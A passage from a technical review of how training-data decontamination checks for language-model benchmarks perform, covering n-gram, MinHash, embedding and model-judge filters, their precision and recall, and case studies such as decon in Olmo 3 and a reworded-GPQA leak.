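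The false-positive rates of 1 to 3 percent are far lower than those in the three human audits. One reason is that the check requires most of a question to recur, not just 13 words of it. The false positives were mainly very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a page of unrelated practice sentences. A long exam question that mainly quotes a statute could cause the same problem, but these 24 benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, mathematics, code and reading comprehension. No person checked GPT-4o-mini's labels, so the rates are less certain than those from the programming audit.

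In code benchmarks, an item's answer can match the training data even when its question doesn't. In one part of the benchmark in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, a search flagged 22.8 percent of items. The code alone matched for 14.2 percent, the question alone for 6.6 percent, and both for 2.1 percent. No training example contained both the question and the code of a single benchmark item, so none of these matches was a leak under a strict definition that requires both to appear together.

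Checks on benchmarks with reading passages also need to distinguish passage overlap from leaked answers. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* found the most 13-gram matches in BoolQ, SciQ and MMLU, and attributes them to passage overlap.

People can classify the same kind of match differently. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a search that tolerates substituted, added and missing words. On seven general benchmarks, it flagged 36 items that an exact search had missed, and the researchers judged 29 of them (81 percent) to be real matches. Eleven of the 29 were the same type of problem as the training text but with different numbers. One asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11, while the training text uses 139 and 19. A model can learn the method from that text but can't copy the answer. If those 11 are not counted as real,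 18 of the 36 remain.

Another of the 29 is an MMLU question about archaeology and the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act. The matching passage that Yoneda and colleagues list is about the skeleton known as Kennewick Man. The two share little beyond the name of the Act and a remark that a difficulty arises. Menezes and colleagues would presumably have classified this match as legal template text.

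### Medicine and law in English

A brief literature search found no comparable human audit of flagged matches for medical benchmarks or English-language legal benchmarks. Researchers run contamination checks in these domains, sometimes with large effects on the training data, but the precision of those checks is unknown.

The largest such gap is in medical exam questions. *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning* describes a filter that removed medical training questions if they matched an evaluation question exactly or shared a 13-gram with one. The filter removed 4,015 of 30,058 questions, or 13.4 percent. Only 188 of these were exact matches, and the other 3,827 were removed for sharing a 13-gram.

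Some of those matches were surely edited copies, but others may have shared only stock phrasing. "Which of the following is the most appropriate next step in management of this patient?" has 15 words, so the filter would match any two questions that end with it, even if one is about asthma and the other about a broken hip. Two-thirds of the removed questions came from a single source based on the US medical licensing exam, where such phrasing is common. Reading a random 200 of the 3,827 would be enough to estimate the filter's precision to within about seven percentage points.

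The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a human review of labels, not flagged matches. Licensed physicians reviewed 500 random test examples in each of three areas and confirmed between 96 and 99 percent of the labels. This shows that the benchmark's labels are mostly right, but not whether test examples leaked into training data. The report acknowledges that no full comparison with the tested models' training data is available.

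*Legal-R1* (2026) describes a filter for legal training data that compares source texts with benchmark items by 20-grams before a program writes training questions from the sources. Its developers filter at this stage because a generated question might paraphrase a leaked text and become hard to detect. They recognise that different cases involve the same statutes, and they aim to remove only direct overlap. Matching 20-grams doesn't guarantee this, because a quoted rule can be long enough to match. The first sentence of Federal Rule 10(b) contains four 20-grams, so the filter could remove an uncontaminated page that quotes it, depending on how much overlap the threshold allows.

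*Is It Novel and Why?* (2026), a paper on patents, reports the closest thing to a human audit in English-language law. The researchers searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open language model, for material from their benchmark. They first searched for "The subject-matter of claim", a phrase that occurs in most of the patent office opinions the benchmark uses. It appeared in 58 documents, most of them records of European patent cases. None was an opinion of the type used in the benchmark, so a check that relied on this phrase alone would have had a precision of zero.

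The researchers then took a random sample of 100 patent claims from the benchmark, searched for the first five words of each, and read the matches. None contained the claim. Because the sample was random, this check is more informative in one respect than an audit of flagged matches. If 3 percent of the claims had been in the training data, a sample of 100 would have had only about a 5 percent chance of missing them all. The result therefore suggests a leak rate below 3 percent, but only for claims whose opening words are unchanged.

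*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), which uses a benchmark of US tax law, tests the models instead of searching their training data. This can produce evidence of a leak, but it can't show how often a text search wrongly flags statutes.

### Why these audits can't measure recall

Zhou and colleagues confirmed 1,530 leaked items, but the program never flagged about 107,000 others. If one in 1,000 of those had leaked, the program would have missed 107 items and its recall would be 93 percent. If one in 20 had leaked, it would have missed 5,350 and its recall would be 22 percent. The annotators would have read the same pairs in both cases, so even perfect labels couldn't show which leak rate was correct.

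Sampling the unflagged items wouldn't easily solve the problem, because someone would have to compare each sampled item with 46 million files to confirm that it had not leaked.

The programming check probably missed leaks. It compared benchmark items with whole files by Jaccard similarity, so a short solution inside a long file would have scored far below 0.7. Eight of the 20 repositories with the most confirmed pairs have names that refer to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. People who publish their LeetCode solutions often put each one in its own short file, which makes a match easier to detect with this measure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their program could have missed some leaks.

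Henzinger didn't try to measure recall, because nobody could find all the near-duplicates among 1.6 billion pages by hand. The 79 percent for the combined program is a share of only the correct pairs that the signatures had already found. But the results for the two separate algorithms put an upper limit on recall.

From the precision figures, the signatures found about 696 million correct pairs and Charikar's algorithm about 815 million. Only about 4 percent of the signature matches, or 73 million pairs, also reached the other algorithm's threshold. Even if all of those were correct, the two algorithms together found at least

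696 + 815 − 73 = 1,438 million

different correct pairs. The signatures therefore found at most 696 of every 1,438, or 48 percent. The combined program kept 79 percent of these, so its recall was at most 38 percent. True recall is lower still if there were pairs that both algorithms missed.

The same method gives an upper limit on the share of leaks found by the exact search in *SoftMatcha 2*. That search flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and a more tolerant search added 29 that the researchers judged to be real leaks. If all 338 were real, the exact search found at most 338 of 367 leaks, or 92 percent. Nobody read the 338, and the limit would be lower if some of them were false. Both searches also rely on finding a similar sequence of words, so both would miss a thoroughly reworded question, and the 92 percent doesn't account for such misses.

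## What checks miss when the leaks are known

Researchers can count the leaks a check misses only if they know where the leaks are before the check runs. Some hide altered copies of documents in a collection, and others label pairs of texts as duplicates beforehand. Checks have found most copies with small wording changes, but almost none of the programming tasks that reappeared in different words.

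### Altered copies of clinical notes

Shenoy and colleagues tested their banding search on 521 clinical notes from a 2014 research challenge. They added ten altered copies, each with 10 percent of a note's words changed at random. They computed the exact Jaccard similarity of every pair, about 141,000 pairs, and counted a pair as similar if it scored above a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A miss was a similar pair that the search did not return as a candidate.

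As the banding formula predicts, adding bands reduced misses and increased false candidates, while lengthening them did the opposite. Raising the threshold also reduced misses and increased false candidates, because fewer pairs then counted as similar. Shenoy and colleagues chose 50 bands of 2, which produced no misses.

Even the worst setting produced only about 250 false positives. In this experiment, a false positive only wastes a comparison, because the exact calculation afterwards discards every pair below the threshold.

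The thresholds look low, but the planted copies needed them, because the program compares 8-grams. If someone changes a share p of the words at random, the share of n-grams that survive is about

s = (1 − p)ⁿ

The two texts then have s of their n-grams in common, and the Jaccard similarity is

J = s / (2 − s)

For p = 0.1 and n = 8, s is 0.43 and J is 0.27. The table gives J for other values, assuming that no n-gram repeats.

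| Words changed | Single words | 8-grams | 13-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.4, hardly any of the ten planted copies would have counted as similar to their originals. A search that missed all of them would still have scored perfectly. The experiment measures what banding misses compared with an exact similarity calculation, but it can't show how many altered copies the exact calculation would miss. In their 10 million real notes, Shenoy and colleagues linked only notes with a similarity above 0.75. Randomly changing 2 percent of a copy's words is enough to bring it just below that threshold.

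Ten copies are also too few for a precise estimate of recall. 50 bands of 2 should find a pair with a similarity of 0.27 about 98 percent of the time, according to the formula. But a search that found only 80 percent of such pairs would find all ten copies about one time in nine.

There were few false candidates because the notes had little text in common. If all 521 notes had followed one template and each pair had a similarity of 0.15, the same setting would have proposed about 92,000 of the 135,000 pairs. The program could still have discarded these, but with 10 million notes there would have been too many comparisons to manage.

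### The best threshold for one kind of duplicate

Khan and colleagues worked with thousands of known duplicates, which they made from scientific articles in many fields. They made half by extracting an article's text again with a different program, which introduces small errors, and the other half by cutting off part of the text at random. They used 24,000 documents to choose the settings for LSHBloom and for an ordinary MinHash index, then tested both on collections of 50,000 documents, of which 10 to 90 percent were duplicates.

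They tried signature lengths from 32 to 256 and thresholds from 0.2 to 1, and compared the results by F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The threshold mattered most. The score was highest at 0.5 and fell as the threshold rose further. Longer signatures generally helped, so Khan and colleagues used 256 numbers per signature. The best n-gram length was one, which means the program compared the sets of single words in two documents and ignored word order.

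With these settings, the check missed 10 to 30 percent of the duplicates (recall of 0.7 to 0.9), even though every duplicate came from the same article as its partner. Two rival methods that look up 5-grams found more duplicates but produced more false positives when duplicates were rare.

The threshold of 0.5 suits the way Khan and colleagues made their duplicates. If half of an article is missing, the rest contains only about half of its n-grams, so J is about 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8 would miss the pair. (J would be higher for single words, because half an article usually contains well over half of its vocabulary.) The best threshold for a collection of reworded exam questions would probably be different. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly imitates the duplication that arises from collecting web text.

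This setting would do badly in a domain with high baseline similarity. The exam questions about the 54-year-old man with chest pain and the 31-year-old man with a severe headache share 9 of their 15 distinct words, so J is 0.6 and the pair is above the threshold. On 8-grams, J is only 0.1. The two lease clauses with different deadlines score 0.78 on single words.

Going back to longer n-grams would help with pairs like these, but a threshold of 0.5 would still be low for documents that share a template. Two unrelated documents reach it once the template makes up two-thirds of each, compared with 89 percent for a threshold of 0.80. Many standard contracts and hospital forms are probably more than two-thirds template. Scientific articles rarely are, so false matches of this kind were unlikely in the tuning set.

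The tuning set was also half duplicates, which hides how much false positives matter when leaks are rare. A check that finds 80 percent of duplicates and wrongly flags 1 percent of other documents has a precision of 99 percent on such a set, but only 0.08 percent if one document in 100,000 contains a leak. Someone tuning a check for contracts would need a test set in which many of the non-duplicate pairs share a template, and would have to weight the errors by how rare leaks are.

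### Sweeps without known answers

Developers sometimes try many thresholds on real data without knowing which items leaked. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *QCBench*, comparing a benchmark of 350 chemistry calculations with 5,006 texts from three scientific datasets that recent models might have trained on.

Their first sweep varied the threshold for fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are. The flagged share fell from 7.43 percent (26 problems) at a threshold of 0.5 to 3.71 percent (13 problems) at 0.6, and stayed there up to 0.9. Those 13 problems came from a separate n-gram search, whose settings didn't change. Fuzzy matching found nothing from 0.7 upwards, so the constant share doesn't show that the estimate of the leak rate is stable.

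The second sweep varied the confidence that the n-gram search required.

| Confidence required | Problems flagged | Share | A phrase that caused a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 191 | 54.57% | "calculate the number of" |
| 0.6 | 61 | 17.43% | "at the normal boiling point" |
| 0.7 | 13 | 3.71% | "what is the oxidation state of" |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.29% | "the ph of the solution after the" |

The phrases are four, five, six and seven words long. These lengths would fit a confidence score equal to the number of consecutive shared words divided by eight. If so, each increase in the threshold requires one more shared word. All four phrases are template text found in any chemistry textbook.

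Xie and colleagues examined some of the closest matches and concluded that they weren't leaks. They nevertheless present the two sweeps as evidence for choosing a setting, but a sweep alone can't provide that evidence.

If none of the 350 problems leaked, the strictest threshold is the best because it raises only one false alarm. If 13 leaked, a confidence threshold of 0.7 could have flagged exactly those 13, or it could have flagged 13 clean problems and missed every leak. The counts in the table would be the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, the researchers could have added altered copies of some problems to the 5,006 texts and recorded the threshold at which the check stopped detecting each copy.

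### Leaks that keep the task and change the words

The planted notes and the scientific articles kept most of their original wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, another version of their Olmo 3 study, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how well standard filters find leaks that do not keep most of the original wording, which they call soft contamination. A training text counts as soft contamination if learning to solve its task is enough to solve the benchmark item, so a harder task that includes the item's task also counts.

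Researchers computed embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of text, comprising all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1 percent sample of the earlier data. A language model judged the closest matches to each item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first accepted. The researchers then ran several published filters on the confirmed pairs to see how many each would remove.

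| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full pipeline for Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full pipeline for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with J of at least 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code embeddings with a similarity of at least 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
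| All methods in the study combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The 0.09 percent for MinHash is one of the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs. Using all the methods together would still have left 89 percent of the CodeForces pairs and over 99 percent of the MBPP pairs in the training data.

These figures don't measure the filters' recall for leaks in general. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, so the easiest leaks to match were probably gone before the search began. The figures also exclude any leaks the embedding search missed. A duplicate was the closest match for 28.4 percent of CodeForces problems, but 75.9 percent had one among the closest 100, so a deeper search would probably have found more.

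The labels contain errors too. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the first model's judgments with their own on 190 pairs. The model recognised at least 96 percent of the pairs that pose the same task. It missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 percent of the MBPP pairs in which the item was only part of the training task. It wrongly labelled at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

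Because of the misses, Spiesberger and colleagues call their estimates of how many items leaked (every MBPP item and 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems) lower bounds. But false positives raise the estimates, and they accumulate when a model judges 100 candidates for each item. If the model wrongly accepted 4.5 percent of the candidates, as it did with unrelated MBPP pairs, 99 percent of items would appear to have a duplicate even if none did.

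This hardly changes the conclusion for MBPP, because about 40 percent of the close matches were duplicates, far more than errors could explain. The CodeForces estimate is less certain because the first model was tested on only 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs. It accepted none of them, but a 1 percent error rate would probably have gone unnoticed in so small a sample. With 100 candidates per problem, that rate would give 63 percent of the problems at least one false duplicate, though the second model should have removed many of these.

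Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether leaks that filters miss can raise scores when they occur at a realistic rate. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. They chose the reasoning benchmark MuSR for the test because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data, and they used 250 of its murder mysteries. To apply the estimated rate, they wrote four new versions of each of 125 mysteries and put these 500 texts into a training set of 10,000 examples.

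After ten passes through the data, the models did better on the other 125 mysteries, which weren't in the training set in any form.

| Model | Score after clean training | Score after training with reworded leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

About half of the gap for Olmo 3 came from the cleanly trained model getting worse, falling from 57.4 percent after five passes. The two Qwen models already had a gap by then. Removing the 125 leaked mysteries from the benchmark wouldn't have corrected any of these scores, because scores also rose on the mysteries that hadn't leaked.

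The effect doesn't appear on every benchmark. In a separate experiment with ZebraLogic logic puzzles, training on reworded puzzles barely changed the scores, and training on the most heavily altered versions lowered them by almost 9 points. Training on reworded MBPP exercises also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, so some of what the model learned was useful outside MBPP.

### Degrees of overlap between programming tasks

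The number of leaks a check misses also depends on how similar two tasks must be for the overlap to count as a leak. In *TRACER*, Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) distinguish three degrees of overlap. They paired tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench with tasks from three datasets for training code models, and labelled 540 of the pairs by hand. Two of the researchers judged each pair independently, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81.

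| Degree of overlap | Pairs | Benchmark task | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | 29 | Return the largest number in a list | The same, in other words |
| Nearly identical | 108 | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position |
| Shared logic | 128 | Return the longest string, breaking ties alphabetically | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | 275 | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a network |

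Di and colleagues' check, TRACER, first rewrites every task in a standard format. It then uses embeddings to discard dissimilar pairs and a language model to classify the rest. Finally, it drops pairs in which either task is trivial, such as adding up a list. To compare TRACER with older methods, they counted all three degrees of overlap as contamination. The last row follows from the label counts and isn't one of their results.

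| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 57% | 58% | 0.57 |
| Similarity of the programs and their text | 76% | 57% | 0.65 |
| An earlier language-model judge | 100% | 17% | 0.29 |
| TRACER | 93% | 91% | 0.92 |
| Flagging every pair | 49% | 100% | 0.66 |

A threshold on embedding similarity alone reached an F1 of 0.58. Flagging every pair would have scored about 0.66, higher than any of the alternatives to TRACER, because 265 of the 540 pairs count as contaminated. The older methods' F1 scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they would work on real training data, where leaks are far rarer.

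The earlier judge flagged about 45 of the 265 contaminated pairs, a recall of 17 percent, and all the pairs it flagged were real. Even with recall this low, it could have found all 29 functionally identical pairs. Almost half of the 265 pairs share only logic, which a stricter definition of contamination would treat as ordinary practice. The same disagreement would arise over a bar exam question and a training text that applies the same rule of evidence to a different accident.

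TRACER's 91 percent covers only pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.5. Di and colleagues sampled no others, so a leak below that level couldn't count as a miss. TRACER also drops trivial tasks. Without this step, precision in sorting pairs into the four categories fell from 91 to 75 percent, because basic exercises recur everywhere. But the rule excludes a trivial exercise even if the training data contains an exact copy of it, and benchmarks such as MBPP have many simple exercises.

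Cost limits the scale of this approach. Having GPT-5 classify all 171,654 candidate pairs would have cost about $1,636. Discarding dissimilar pairs first left 13,489 and reduced the cost to $129, with no loss of accuracy. At roughly one cent per pair, comparing 10,000 benchmark items with all 360 million documents in C4 would cost over $30 billion, so a cheaper search has to select the pairs for the language model to judge.

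### Reworded GPQA questions in a published dataset

Model developers sometimes reword benchmark questions to make training data. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe how this caused a leak in Soofi S, a model from a German research consortium. They had prepared a dataset of reworded training questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. One of the benchmarks was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that are all test questions but carry the default label "train". The program that assembled the data selected questions by label, so the model trained on reworded test questions.

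Outsiders discovered the leak by reading the dataset after its release. Droste and colleagues then checked the other benchmarks and found the same mistake with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

The leak had not been apparent from the scores. During the training phase that included the reworded questions, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent. Over the same period, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0, so GPQA-Diamond's gain of 11.1 points didn't stand out. The whole dataset of reworded questions made up only about 0.05 percent of the data for that phase. Nobody can tell from these curves how much of the gain came from the leak, and Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores.

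They have made two changes to prevent this from happening again. The program now selects questions from a list based on each benchmark's original publication, which addresses the cause. They also screen the final training data for n-grams that match their benchmarks. Judging by the results for Olmo 3, this screen would probably catch few reworded questions. The withdrawn version of the dataset contains reworded test questions whose origin is known, so running the screen on it would show how many the screen misses.

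## What developers report when they clean training data

Developers who clean their training data usually report how many documents or benchmark items a check flagged, but seldom how many of those flags were right. Readers therefore have to judge the numbers by how the check works. *Olmo 3*, from December 2025, documents its check, a public program called decon, in unusual detail. Decon has also been used for at least one later family of models.

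The developers ran decon only on data for the later stages of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end. Decon looks for the benchmarks' training questions as well as their test questions, since some of the developers' evaluations use both.

### From a sampled n-gram to a cluster

If each word counts as one token, the bar exam question that quotes the first sentence of Federal Rule 10(b) is 100 tokens long. One training document is a study site's page that copied the question and its answer. Another is a court's web page that quotes the rule.

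decon first divides every benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a source passage. It then builds an index that lists which questions contain each n-gram. The default n-gram has five tokens, so the exam question has 96 of them.

Looking up every n-gram in the training data would take too long, so decon samples them at regular intervals. If it sampled every five tokens, for example, three or four lookups would fall inside the quoted sentence. Both documents therefore produce hits, and sampling doesn't help separate the leak from the template text.

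Some n-grams, perhaps "which of the following is", are so common in benchmark questions that a match is weak evidence of contamination. When decon matches one of these "hot" n-grams, it moves forward one token at a time and starts a comparison only if it reaches a rarer match before a miss. It therefore doesn't flag documents that share only stock exam phrases with a benchmark, but it would also miss a leaked question made up entirely of such phrases.

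Decon searches outwards in both directions from a rarer hit and collects the n-grams that match. It stops checking for a benchmark item after 11 misses. The matching stretch of text is called a cluster. The cluster contains 19 of the question's 96 n-grams on the court's page and all 96 on the study site.

The allowance for misses lets decon follow a leak through small edits. If someone replaces x tokens in a row, the number of n-grams that no longer match is

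misses = x + n − 1

With 5-grams, a cluster can span a gap of up to six tokens, assuming the count restarts after each match. Two leases that differ only in short blanks therefore form one cluster, just as a lightly edited leak does.

### How decon scores a cluster

The question's score is the share of its n-grams that the cluster contains, with rare n-grams weighted more heavily. *Olmo 3* describes computing the weights while indexing the benchmarks, so "rare" apparently means rare among benchmark items. An exam's stock phrases therefore get little weight. Thousands of web pages quote the sentence from Rule 10(b), but if it occurs in only one benchmark question, it counts as much as the invented facts around it. This does no harm here, because the sentence makes up only about 20 percent of the question.

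Because the score is a share and not a sum of weights, a complete copy scores 1 however common its wording is.

Weighting helps less when most of the question is template text. Suppose a question includes a hospital note with 900 n-grams from a template and 100 of its own, and 500 of the 100,000 indexed items use the same template. Another patient's note on that template contains 90 percent of the question's n-grams, and weighting lowers its score only from 0.90 to 0.81.

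decon also requires a closer match for short questions, which carry less information. *Olmo 3* gives the adjustment as

adjusted score = score × (1 − 0.2 × (L − 20) / 30), for lengths L between 20 and 50 tokens

The multiplier is 1 for shorter questions and 0.8 for longer ones. Taken literally, this would penalise long questions, which is the opposite of the stated aim. But the names of the settings begin with "perfect match decay", which suggests that the multiplier applies to the threshold. In that case, a question of up to 20 tokens would need a perfect match, and one of 50 or more would need an 80 percent match. A later step lowers the scores of items that are short overall, unless the match is perfect.

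These rules remove partial matches between short texts, such as two lease clauses with different deadlines, but they can't remove an exact match with a generic title such as "Copy an array", which will appear in documents unrelated to the benchmark.

The last step combines the scores for the question, answer and passage. The weights depend on which parts the benchmark item has.

| Copied into the training document | Item with question, answer and passage | Question and answer | Question and passage |
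|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The question alone | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Everything except the question | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

When a question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, decon moves up to half of its weight to the other parts.

Decon searches for questions first, which helps most with benchmarks built on public documents, such as CUAD. If decon treats the contract as the source passage, a copy of the contract alone wouldn't trigger a comparison.

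For items with an answer, decon also checks whether the answer appears near the question. *Olmo 3* is inconsistent about whether this is required. Under its definitions, a strong match on an informative question is sufficient, but its scoring rules require the answer to be nearby.

A matching answer is good evidence of contamination only if the answer is distinctive. The other patient's note scored 0.81 on the question, which contributes 0.60 to the combined score. If the correct answer is "no", that word will almost certainly appear somewhere in the note, raising the total to 0.85. The developers had a similar problem with multiple-choice benchmarks and improved precision by matching the full text of the answer instead of its letter.

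### What decon found in Olmo 3's data

Much of the contamination came from public training datasets, including Flan, a collection of tasks made by putting benchmark questions and answers into templates. In many cases the benchmark's fields matched exactly and only the wording between them was new. This is the reverse of the problem with contracts and notes, because here the template text surrounded a real leak. Many of the leaks were entire test or validation sets rather than isolated questions.

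The developers also trained a model on the uncleaned data to see how much the leaks had raised its scores. Cleaning lowered the scores on several benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension benchmarks DROP and SQuAD. But it also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's training examples, so part of the drop in scores may come from losing legitimate training data. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked completely, yet the model did better on it after cleaning. Marin's developers, who work on a different model, suggest this may be because the leaked copies were in a different format from the test.

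Decon's developers chose its threshold by reading matches and adjusting it, and they give no figures for precision or recall. The first version failed to remove SQuAD because of a preprocessing error, and it handled DROP badly because DROP's questions are short and depend on a long passage. The final version still missed nearly all the reworded programming tasks in Spiesberger and colleagues' test.

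### Longer n-grams in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, describes using decon with 8-grams for questions instead of 5-grams. The team removed every document that scored at least 0.85.

Using 8-grams instead of 5-grams reduces matches on shared wording. The two lease clauses share four of their six 5-grams but only one of their three 8-grams. The descriptions of the 54-year-old and the 31-year-old in the emergency department share four 5-grams but only one 8-gram.

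It also makes the check less tolerant of edits. For example, a study site might copy a 100-token question and its answer but change a few isolated tokens in the question. The scores below assume that all n-grams have equal weight and that the team kept decon's other settings.

| Tokens changed | Score with 5-grams | Score with 8-grams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
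| 4 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The check would remove a copy with three changes if it used 5-grams but keep it if it used 8-grams. Moving from 5-grams to 8-grams also reduces the longest gap a cluster can contain from six tokens to three.

The K2-Horizon team removed 88,625 documents, which contained 197,149 matches with benchmark items. Two datasets were still being cleaned and will add about 8,500 documents to the number removed. Around 172,000 of the matches scored at least 0.95. In the example above, changing even one token would bring the score below that level, so most of the matches were practically verbatim. This could mean that most leaks are verbatim, or just that the check finds few that aren't.

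If a benchmark item consists of a question and an answer, a complete copy of the question alone scores at most 0.75 under decon's weights, which is below the threshold of 0.85. The check would therefore leave a page of past exam questions in the training data if the answers were on a separate page.

The K2-Horizon team scanned its training data for 208 benchmarks, then removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. This is enough to protect the published scores, but someone who later tests a K2-Horizon model on one of the other benchmarks can't assume that the team removed its questions.

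### Rules for law, code and security

*Legal-R1*, a paper on a model for Chinese law, uses 20-grams because different cases often cite the same statutes. This length is hard to compare with the others because 20 Chinese characters make only about 12 words. If the n-grams consist of characters, a match requires no more shared text than a 13-gram match in English. The filter removes a source text when the overlap exceeds a "predefined threshold", but the paper doesn't report the threshold or how many texts were removed.

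For some legal questions, no n-gram length would work. LawBench, one of the two benchmarks used to test the model, has 500 questions that ask for the exact wording of a provision, so the statute is both template text and the answer. If the filter keeps a document that quotes the provision, the model can learn the answer from it, but removing the document takes away a source for the law the model is meant to learn.

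*CIDR* uses a much stricter rule for its industrial code, removing any file that shares 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution. The 907 removals are concentrated in ten benchmark tasks, with a list-splitting idiom alone accounting for 380. MBPP solutions translated into other programming languages account for 697 of the removals, and the original Python versions for only 26. PHP makes up almost half of the training data and Python about 5 percent, so these counts may reflect the collection's mix of languages more than which solutions people copied.

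The repositories' version history could give a minimum number of false positives among the removals, without anyone having to judge the code. HumanEval and MBPP appeared in 2021, and many of the repositories are older. Matching lines that a company wrote before 2021 can't be copies of a benchmark solution, so removing them was unnecessary.

*Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* also uses 13-grams in its audit, but it flags benchmark items instead of training files. It compares one training set with two parts of a benchmark and gets very different results for each.

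| Part of the benchmark | Items | Question matches | Code matches | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of ready-made code | 530 | 8.7% | 16.2% | 22.8% |
| Forum discussions | 2,883 | 0.03% | 6.2% | 6.3% |

The matches among the catalogue's questions are short generic titles, such as "Copy an array", which the program compares whole. Forum users write long, detailed questions, and only one of those matched. If the audit had ignored texts of fewer than 13 words, the match rate for the catalogue's questions would have fallen to zero and the catalogue's total rate to about 16 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining overlap largely to recurring standard code, but they don't report that anyone read the code matches.

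The developers tested whether the flagged items affected the results. The task is to find the right piece of code for a question, and the score, from 0 to 1, is higher when the right piece ranks near the top. Without the flagged items, their own model's score on the catalogue barely changed, from 0.7366 to 0.7369. The score of a general-purpose Google model, which they hadn't trained on this data, fell from about 0.708 to 0.690. That model apparently found the flagged items easier for some other reason, so a lower score after cleaning isn't enough to show that a model had memorised leaked items.

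### Security texts that resemble each other in meaning

Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with embeddings in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. While developing a security chat model at Cisco, they wanted to know which public training datasets contained security benchmarks. They found that embeddings of security texts tend to be similar by default, partly because the texts share so much vocabulary.

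One benchmark question is about what could go wrong if a developer compares two strings with "==" in a security check. It matched a training example that explains the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript. The topics are close, but the training example doesn't mention security.

The researchers raised the similarity threshold to 0.8 to reduce such matches. They also mention a range of 0.75 to 0.95, so it isn't clear which threshold produced the published figures. They then gave a language model some of the matches and asked it to separate real overlap from texts on the same subject. The table shows how many benchmark items each method flagged in Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and answers for training chat models.

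| Benchmark | Shared 8-grams | Embeddings | Embeddings, confirmed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-500 (security) | 0% | 28% | 0.6% |
| SecBench (security) | 0.3% | 24% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.2% | 83% | 4.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 100% | 46% |

For CyberMetric-500, the embedding search flagged 140 of the 500 questions, and the model confirmed three. If the model judged all 140, the search's precision was about 2 percent. But Weerawardhena and colleagues say they had only a subset of the matches judged, so the model may not have judged some of the other 137.

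General benchmarks had higher rates than the security benchmarks before the model's judgment, because school mathematics problems also resemble one another.

The researchers also ran the checks on Primus-Reasoning, a dataset whose creators had openly used questions from the security benchmark CTIBench. Because the leak was known, this test gives some information about recall, which developers rarely report.

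| Part of CTIBench | Exact match | Shared 8-grams | Embeddings | Embeddings, confirmed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.4% | 32.0% | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| Causes of vulnerabilities | 83.1% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 74.9% |
| Severity of vulnerabilities | 83.1% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

If all the exact matches are real leaks, the embedding search and the model together found at most 31 percent of the leaked multiple-choice questions (10.2 of every 33.4) and at most 90 percent of the leaked questions on causes. Some of the misses may be deliberate, because the embedding search discarded pairs with a similarity above 0.95 and left them to the exact search. The test confirms that the checks can detect a large verbatim leak, but it provides little evidence about whether they can detect reworded questions, which is the reason for using embeddings.

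### Leaks that look like common wording

Some developers try to identify template text by how often it occurs. The GPT-3 paper, for example, exempts 13-grams that match more than ten training documents, but this rule also exempts widely copied exam questions.

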